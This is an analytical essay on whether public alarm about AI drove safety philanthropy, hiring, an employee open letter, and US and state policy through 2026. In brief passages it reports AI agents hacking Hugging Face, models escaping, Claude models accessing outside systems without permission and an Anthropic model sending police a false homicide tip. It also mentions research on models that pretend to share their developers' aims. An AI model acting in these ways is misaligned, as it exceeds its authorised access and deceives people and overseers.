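Most of the large grants came before peaks in public attention, which suggests that public alarm did not drive this giving. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when people thought it "really weird", as Berger recalls, and Redwood's first grants predate ChatGPT by a year. Commitments doubled in 2025, a fairly quiet period between the open letters of 2023 and the uproar of September 2026. The May 2026 recruitment post already included a forecast of about $1 billion in AI grants that year. The record month of August ended just before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread set off what Axios called an online panic.

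The Hugging Face hack in July might have prompted some of the August grants, since Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. But the May forecast suggests that most of the increase was already planned. It is harder to rule out that the warnings of 2023 took two years to affect grant budgets, because three annual totals are too few to show whether they did.

The head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking cites AI's rapid progress, programs that write software, the AI companies' revenue growth, and an expected wave of new donations as reasons for speeding up, but not public alarm. The companies' success therefore makes future donors richer and persuades existing ones that powerful AI is close. If the companies did worse, donors might have less to give and feel less urgency about giving it.

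Attention more plausibly influences the companies' own spending. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It had faced increased scrutiny since the hack. Here too, the hack may have caused both the scrutiny and the spending, because it was a reason to spend on security whether or not anyone wrote about it.

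### Who funds concern about AI

Donors who worried about AI risk before the public did might also have persuaded the public to worry. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors linked to effective altruism, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

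Her October 2026 map totalled $2.88 billion, but it mixes past grants with projections. The projected gifts depend most on share prices, and some may never arrive. The Bull Moose Project reported much larger sums, with $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged. Its report put gifts to election candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at a little over $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's account of these sums deceptive.

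Polls count against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. Belief that AI could endanger humanity stayed roughly flat from 2023 to October 2026, while Coefficient's yearly commitments grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If donors were paying to spread fear of extinction, they had very little success. They may have had more success in making AI a political priority, since polls show that it has become a higher one. Sacks is right that some of the money is meant to influence what people hear, because Coefficient's recruitment post lists "strategic communications" among the areas it works on. But most of the large grants that Coefficient describes are for research.

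Tuna's defence is that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful, but "there aren't comparable incentives to ensure these systems are deployed and integrated safely". Berger adds that philanthropy is the right way to support causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority support. Companies are also spending about $650 on AI for every dollar of Coefficient's $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, and OpenAI matched that $1 billion in a single announcement about cyberdefence.

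Other critics think the donors are too close to the industry. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its method. Although SaferAI has issued three downgrades, the newsletter objects to the arrangement whatever the ratings are.

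Pledges of shares will make this conflict of interest more common. If a safety group found a fault serious enough to cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the co-founders' pledge would lose about $11 billion, some of which might have gone to groups like that one. The newsletter argues that an early investor in a drug company would have to disclose funding the institute that evaluates its drugs, while no regulator requires the same in AI safety.

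## How attention affects who works in AI and what staff demand

Grants for AI safety mostly pay salaries, so they only help if capable people want the jobs. The field is still small. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy and advocacy. The count leaves out many university researchers and Chinese groups, and it includes some people who spend only part of their time on AI safety. If a wave of attention led a thousand people to move into the field and they all found work, the workforce would nearly double.

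### From a book or a video to a job

Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant, and in early 2023 he paused the PhD to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He concluded that the biggest danger was AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do that. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, tells his story and seven others.

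He took about eight years to get from the book to the company. The simple feedback model assumed that people react within one period, but students who first heard about AI risk in September 2026 may not be doing safety research until the 2030s. Mid-career people can move faster if somebody hires them.

80,000 Hours (2025), a careers advice organisation, reports giving away 32,312 books in 2024. In July 2025 it released a 34-minute video about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The video had 8.9 million views by December, according to the team's *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, which works out at 11 cents per hour of viewing. The team guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. On those guesses,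 the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between about 33 cents and $33. The team says it has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything different afterwards.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos. They estimated the minutes watched by multiplying a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share that people watch. They multiplied this by ratings for the importance of the audience, how well the message comes across, and how far Abramovitch and Chen agree with it, then divided by what the channel had spent. For example, if 100,000 people each watch a third of a ten-minute video that cost $5,000, the video gets about 67 minutes of viewing per dollar. If the audience is mostly students choosing careers and gets a rating of 4, and the other ratings are 1, the score is 267.

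Good channels scored between 150 and 300. For comparison, a dollar would pay someone earning the world's average income to watch for ten minutes. But the ratings are guesses, and people also dispute the raw data. One creator used his own figures for viewing time and costs to recalculate the score for his short videos, and got 389 instead of 18. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to make people act.

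Applications to 80,000 Hours for career advice rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, but the timing doesn't fit very well with the growth in public attention to AI. The largest jump, from 2,193 to 5,663, came in 2022, and ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that year. In 2023, the year of the open letters about extinction, applications grew by 40%. The organisation's spending had nearly doubled in 2022, so its promotion probably brought in many of the applicants. It later spent $4.8 million on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and concluded in 2025 that these were not attracting enough promising people for the money.

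Some people take a course next. BlueDot, which runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours, has more than 10,000 alumni. The most ambitious apply for fellowships. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that 2,203 people applied to the summer 2026 programme. Language models screened out some applications and scored the rest, which left 804 people. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 accepted.

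| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Views of the AI 2027 video by December 2025 | 8.9 million |
| Alumni of the online courses, all years | over 10,000 |
| Applications for career advice, 2024 | 9,444 |
| Advice calls, 2024 | 1,317 |
| Fellowship applications, summer 2026 | 2,203 |
| Fellowship offers | 126 |
| Offers accepted | 108 |
| People known to have found a post through the 80,000 Hours job board, 2024 | 142 |

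Every figure in the table comes from the organisation that ran that step. The rows count different people in different years, so they don't show a person's chances of going from watching a video to getting a job. The job board figure includes causes other than AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number may be up to three times as high.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were already in the field or likely to join it to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and 4% named Bostrom's. This suggests that warnings lead people into the field mainly when someone follows up in person. But the survey left out everyone who heard the same warnings and did something else. The team was also partly judging its own grants, because 60% of respondents named organisations or programmes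 it funded.

### More applicants for the same places

80,000 Hours gave 1,423 advice calls in 2022 and 1,317 in 2024, although applications rose by two thirds over that period. It gave about one call for every three applications in 2020 and about one for every seven in 2024. It had raised its standards for accepting people, and it named staffing as the main limit on growth. The fellowship has a similar problem. If applications for the summer programme had doubled to 4,406 while the number of offers stayed at 126, the acceptance rate would have dropped from 5.7% to 2.9% and no more people would have entered the field. At most, the additional attention could have improved the quality of those who got in.

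At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can train only a few people at a time, so even organisations with spare money hire only people who need little supervision. These organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, which makes it hard for someone who discovered the subject through a video to get noticed. In 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people may complete fellowships, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier.

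*How much technical talent is there* (2026) argues the opposite, that the bottleneck is access to technical talent, and looks for that talent in IT consulting firms. The two views can be reconciled, because attention quickly produces beginners, while the field is short of people who can lead research. Watching a video doesn't teach someone to do that.

Experienced people from other professions are also struggling to get into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to join the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and one candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet posts stay empty for months because employers would rather leave them unfilled than hire the wrong person.

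Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals outside the usual circles. But they also mentioned upheaval in government, non-profit and technology jobs, which had left experienced people looking for work. Both would increase applications, and the interviews are not enough to separate their effects. Most of the job-seekers had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they are probably not typical.

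Recruits' later careers are even harder to track. MATS (2026) reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. BlueDot advertises that a quarter of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that rate applied to all 10,000 alumni, they would have landed 2,500 such roles, more than twice the 2025 count of full-time safety workers. Either the term covers much more than jobs at safety organisations, or the rate describes only some of the courses. HIP, another group that helps people change careers, removed some changes from its totals because they never happened. 80,000 Hours (2026) found that about half the people hired to fill posts it sought candidates for had never been in its database, which means many people reach these jobs by routes it does not track.

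### Worried researchers at AI companies

The path can also lead to a job at an AI company rather than an independent group. Another person in the Coefficient post, Gabe, received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, when he started at Harvard. He joined a few students who met in a dining hall to discuss the subject, and later ran the university's AI safety group. Eventually several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

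People who fear AI have good reasons to work at an AI company. These companies have the most capable models, which outsiders often can't study closely, and they make the decisions that matter most. People with this fear will tend to prefer the company that looks most careful, so a reputation for caution helps with hiring. OpenAI's founders knew this when they discussed the moral high ground in their emails.

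The same preference later drew staff from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. In August John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic, saying that he wanted to concentrate on making AI do what people intend. He left after about six months. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 showed that a reputation for caution can also raise expectations that a company fails to meet. These few famous cases show that reputation can attract people, but not how many of Anthropic's staff would have come anyway for the pay or the research.

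Pay is a serious rival explanation. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the few people who can design and train leading models have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. MATS (2026) says fellows on its winter 2027 programme will receive $6,400 a month. Most safety researchers could never get the largest packages, but the gap between company and non-profit pay is wide enough to influence many of them. Anthropic's shares have also made many of its employees rich, which would help keep them there whatever they thought of its caution.

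Recruits who worry about AI risk can make a company's products better. MATS's interviewees said that staff who build safety measures into a model have to reduce harmful answers without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Anyone who can do that understands how to improve a model in general. The training method that made ChatGPT pleasant to use, in which a model learns from people's preferences between its answers, came partly from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI to learn what people want. So a warning about AI can lead a talented person to join a cautious company, whose improved products then push rivals to move faster.

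People who recruit for the field disagree about whether it is good for recruits to join AI companies. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader hoped that recent recruitment would not produce many new employees for the companies and called that "a plus not a minus". The case for sending people there is that companies will build the models anyway and somebody competent should work on their safety. The same argument led founders to start AI companies. It is more convincing for an employee who works only on safety, because one more safety researcher adds much less to the race than one more laboratory, but it is weaker if the employee's work mostly makes the product easier to sell. An 80% figure that counts every former fellow with a safety job at a company as a success does not distinguish between these cases.

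### Pacing the Frontier

Worried employees can also press for change from inside. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

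The letter drew 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of its other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also lists employees of Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

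The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The signatories' comments showed wide disagreement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. The letter was not purely a staff initiative, since two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

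The letter probably doesn't count as pressure on employers, because Amodei, one of its signatories, is himself an employer and its request went to the government. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. No company had to give anything up, and the letter contained no threat to resign. By the signatories' reasoning, though, it made sense to go to the government, because a company that slowed down alone to satisfy its staff would only fall behind.

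Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter's value lay in "common knowledge", meaning that people not only share a belief but know that others share it. If a thousand researchers want a way to slow down but each thinks hardly anyone else does, they all keep quiet, and the silence reinforces their mistake. A public list of names corrects the mistake for all of them at once and makes it safer for the next person to speak. Merton's depositors similarly learned of one another's fears from the queue at the bank.

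When the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown in September, they may have been responding to their staff, but several of them had been moving toward that position before the letter appeared. Demis Hassabis had already called for an international body to set standards for new models, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. On the day of the letter, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. He was responding to the escape of OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed a week earlier. The escape may also have prompted some of the signatures, but it is unlikely to have prompted the letter itself, because the text does not mention it and collecting a thousand names from rival companies probably takes longer than a week.

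Staff have influence over these companies because they are hard to replace, which is also why some are paid so much. Their influence may not last. MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over routine work. If the companies automate AI research, they will need fewer of the people who signed the letter and have less reason to worry about losing them.

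## How attention reaches lawmakers and what they do with it

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took their request to the US government because they thought no company would slow down alone. Lawmakers never have time for every subject put before them, so a warning about AI has to displace another subject before anyone drafts a bill. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which some subjects get the attention of the public or lawmakers and others don't.

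### How a subject gets onto the agenda

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The answers were almost the same as the issues the news media were covering. They concluded that the media have much more influence over what people think about than over what they think (summarised in Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). The polls on AI look similar. In 2026 the share of Americans who saw AI as a political priority tripled, while the share who thought it could endanger humanity hardly moved.

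The match between the issues in the news and the issues voters listed in Chapel Hill does not prove that the news influenced voters, because a war would appear on both lists anyway. But Bruinsma and colleagues also cite Swedish research that looked at changes over time and found that issues with more coverage came to seem more important to the public.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention tends to rise and fall, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and they demand a quick solution. Gradually they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and their interest moves to another subject. The agencies that governments created during the alarm usually survive. Public discussion of extinction from AI went through most of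 this cycle between the open letters of 2023 and early 2026, when attention was low. Downs also thought that a subject could regain attention after its first decline, as AI did in September 2026.

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in the 1980s why Congress acts on a problem after ignoring it for years. He thought three things had to coincide: officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. He called the short period when all three hold a policy window. One opened in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Senators already had a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, and nobody wanted to defend the images. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and sent it to the House, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US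 Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) is the most direct test so far of whether public attention to AI influences Congress. Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, collected texts from January 2017 to December 2019. They included 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mention artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to sort the texts by frame, the aspect of AI that each one emphasizes. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers harms such as bias and threats to safety, and the competition frame covers rivalry with other countries, mainly China.

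Schiff then counted each group's messages week by week. Two counts that both grow over three years will look related even if neither influences the other, so his method works mostly with changes from one week to the next, and it allows an unusual week to affect the following one. It tests whether Congress tweeted unusually often about AI in the weeks when the public did.

A rise of one standard deviation in public tweets was associated with 22.4% more AI tweets from Congress in the same week, while a rise of one standard deviation in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4% more from the public. The table gives the results by frame, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if the two groups were unrelated, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

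| | Congress's tweets when the public tweets more | The public's tweets when Congress tweets more |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | +22.4% (0.003) | +2.4% (0.002) |
| Innovation frame | +20.2% (0.015) | +1.7% (0.042) |
| Ethics frame | +13.1% (0.149) | +2.8% (0.161) |
| Competition frame | +3.7% (0.733) | +1.4% (0.694) |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics, where the link could be due to chance. The overall effect is about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff calculates the percentage increase from an average of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but his total of 1,477 over three years implies an average of about 9.5, which would make the increase about 16%.

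The gap between 22.4% and 2.4% is also weaker evidence about who led than it looks, because members of Congress tweeted so rarely about AI that two extra tweets could be a large percentage increase. If the public's tweets rose from 31,000 to 32,000 in a busy week and Congress's rose from seven to nine, the increase would be 3% for the public and 29% for Congress, whichever group moved first. The p-values are nearly the same in both directions throughout the table, as one would expect if the method can detect that both groups were busy in the same weeks but not which group started it.

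Schiff's other method is better suited to that question. It predicts each group's count from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks. The public's tweets accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress's tweets did not help predict the public's.

Even so, a common cause could produce this result. If a company demonstrates a striking new program, enthusiasts will tweet about it that evening and a senator's office may respond the following week. The public then appears to lead Congress, although both reacted to the program. Schiff says that his models leave out such events and that nobody can safely read the results as cause and effect. He thinks a hidden cause is less likely where the influence seems to run only one way, but two groups that react to the same event at different speeds would also produce a one-way pattern.

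People who put #AI in their tweets are not typical of the public either. Only 5% of their tweets used the ethics frame, compared with 28% of Congress's. Over the three years, the ethics share rose from almost nothing to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% among these users. They probably did not get members of Congress interested in the harms of AI. The New York Times is more likely to have done so, since most of its AI articles mentioned ethics from the start, though its link with Congress on that frame also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.079).

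An earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress. AI may have been an exception in those years, or the two studies may define the public differently. Schiff's data also come from a period when few people outside the industry had strong opinions about AI and hardly anyone voted on it, and they end almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

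Later research has mostly looked at who takes part in the public debate. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14, so the researchers conclude that academics are steering the debate. That is plausible for a technical subject, but a count of authors does not show whether politicians listened. Swedish politicians may also have written little because the European Union, not their own parliament, was writing the law.

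### What warnings do to readers

If public worry reaches lawmakers, it matters which warnings produce it. Critics of extinction talk have long complained that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others saw five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

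The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce worry about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

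This largely answers the complaint for readers, who can worry about two things at once. But a Senate committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software. If extinction talk crowds out other issues, it probably does so on the agendas of editors and officials, and experiments on readers cannot detect that.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make people aware of threats to humanity, found larger effects with a weaker design. In April 2023 it gave each of seven groups of 50 Americans one article or video about AI and extinction, and asked them the same questions before and after. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The summary of the study describes no control group, so some of the rise may come from participants who guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory concludes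 that trusted outlets persuade better, because The Economist's article raised awareness in 52% of its readers and two Fox News items in about 30% of theirs. But the groups were small, so The Economist's lead over CNN (52% against 48%) amounts to two people.

The Observatory's most useful result comes from asking participants, before they had read anything, to name events that could cause human extinction within a century. AI was named by 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. (The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but it is 78%.) ChatGPT became famous and the first open letter appeared between those dates, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

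People who worry about AI do not necessarily write to their representatives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study by campaigners, tried to find out which messages would prompt them to. In October 2025, it showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them each time to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

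The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages without showing whether any of them would move people to act. The campaigners' own focus groups give reason to doubt the winning message. People cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The campaigners also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which registered near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025, but Google reports searches relative to their peak, so a large peak makes earlier interest look negligible.

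### From ChatGPT to the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models. The Center for AI Safety published its warning about extinction in May. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills about AI that year, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and 14 of them became law, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). In November the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

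ChatGPT drove much of both the public attention to AI and the legislation, because it got people talking and gave legislators practical reasons to act. Three states passed laws on generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising, and those laws can be explained without a letter about extinction.

Like the Citrini essay, the letters contained no new facts, so any effect they had came from attention. Their influence is easiest to see in what the leaders discussed. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of whether machines might wipe out humanity had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. A chatbot that writes essays would not by itself lead a prime minister to ask that question. By then the journal *Nature* had published an editorial against such talk, which suggests how prominent it had become.

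The warnings probably did not reach these leaders through voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both letters and the summit. Scientists and company heads had signed the letters, and politicians could hear from such people directly. These months therefore fit Kingdon's account, in which specialists wait with a problem and a proposal, better than the idea that alarmed citizens pressed their governments.

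The EU's AI Act, the largest law of the period, owed the least to the public attention of 2023. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, so ChatGPT and the letters could have influenced its contents but not prompted the proposal.

In the United States, the increase in bills did not lead to a general law on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses a series of Senate hearings called "Oversight of AI". The first three were about rules, principles and legislation, and the fourth was about the future of journalism. The American safety institute survived after the alarm faded, as Downs would have expected, but the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *How new issues become polarized*.

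### From the Hugging Face hack to the accord

In 2026 officials had accidents as well as warnings to react to. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, other companies disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta reported one from its tests. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

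The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is closely tied to the accidents. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so it may predate Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Given its job, the FTC would have had reason to ask about the hacks even if few people had read about them. It could also act without Congress, because it already has power over unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. That power is much better suited to deciding whether a company misled its customers about safety than whether it should be building such models.

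Accidents also prompted a reporting rule. In early October, after Anthropic's models had misused government systems, President Trump's new task force on AI announced that all AI companies must report and repair such incidents immediately. If companies comply, reported incidents will probably rise even if their models behave no worse, and each report may become news.

The Senate's response to Coxon's resignation is the best evidence from 2026 that attention alone can have an effect. On 10 September, people familiar with the negotiations told the news site Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, and that the resignation was the main motive. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes these talks. Coxon's warning was an old one, and the hack had been public knowledge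 for seven weeks. Still, the warning might have moved fewer senators without the hack to make it credible, and another senator, Josh Hawley, began his own inquiry by sending OpenAI 16 questions about the hack. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week for mandatory national safety rules, so the senators were not hearing only from worried outsiders.

No bill appeared. Everett and Gold wrote on 16 September that the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The House then went into recess until after the elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

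Later that day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia announced a voluntary accord. It calls for each company that trains advanced models to monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all three. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which they probably would not have thought to promise before July. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn it into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

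The accidents explain the accord's contents. Its timing, three weeks after Coxon's thread and five weeks before an election, probably had more to do with public attention, because the accord gave the president something to show worried voters without passing legislation. If he hoped to calm them, it didn't work quickly, since the share of Americans who wanted Washington to focus on AI rose again in October.

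In early September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills. Under one, the state will approve independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, well before the hack, though the attention of 2026 may have made them easier to sign.

### Why wide support produced little law

By October about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Bills with even wider support in one chamber of Congress have failed in the other. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, but it died in the House. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill about who pays for the electricity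 that data centres use, but it failed in the Senate, where it had the support of 57 senators and needed 60.

Attention to a subject just before an election can make a law less likely, as the data-centre bill shows. The bill would have required utility regulators to consider a standard under which large users of power pay for the upgrades they need. Republicans presented it as a message to regulators. Democrats, who had a stricter version, said that a requirement to "consider" something was no requirement at all. According to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026), they also knew that the bill's sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race and would have campaigned on its passage. Both parties wanted to be seen to act on data centres, so neither wanted the other to take the credit.

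AI safety bills faced other obstacles. Republican leaders wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws, and the House and Senate disagreed about how much responsibility companies should bear for children's safety. As of 21 July, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026). Trump opposed new regulation throughout, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition as one reason lawmakers could not agree. Groups with AI industry money were also spending heavily on the elections.

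Public opinion pushed politicians less than one would expect from the figure of eight in ten. People can think human control of AI is extremely important and still vote on other issues, and in October only about a fifth of Americans put AI among their top five priorities for Washington. About four in ten trusted neither party to handle it. A party has little reason to spend scarce Senate time on a difficult bill if it expects no credit for acting and expects its opponents to share any blame.

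The FTC, the White House and the California legislature all acted sooner than Congress. The FTC used powers it already had, the White House needed only the companies' signatures, and one party controls California. Congress has to get a new bill through both chambers and past the president, and each stage gives opponents a chance to stop it.

### The votes on data centres

Some voters restricted data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, without waiting for Congress. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Rosebud Consulting, cited in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), counted 44 restrictions that passed, 21 of them in Ohio. The only result in favour of data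 centres came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Each of these measures concerned a building that might go up nearby, and none needed 60 votes in the Senate or a president's signature. More than half began as citizens' initiatives. Technology companies and their allies spent about 100 times as much as the local campaigns, according to a group called Data Center Resistance, but lost almost everywhere.

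The votes, however, are poor evidence that warnings about AI change policy. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that people an organiser met while canvassing in Florida kept bringing up utility bills and data centres, and it attributes the opposition to electricity prices, water and pollution. These are direct effects of the buildings, and people would object to them whatever the computers inside were used for. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combines the two, we can't tell how many of those voters were thinking of AI escaping human control and how many of their electricity bills.

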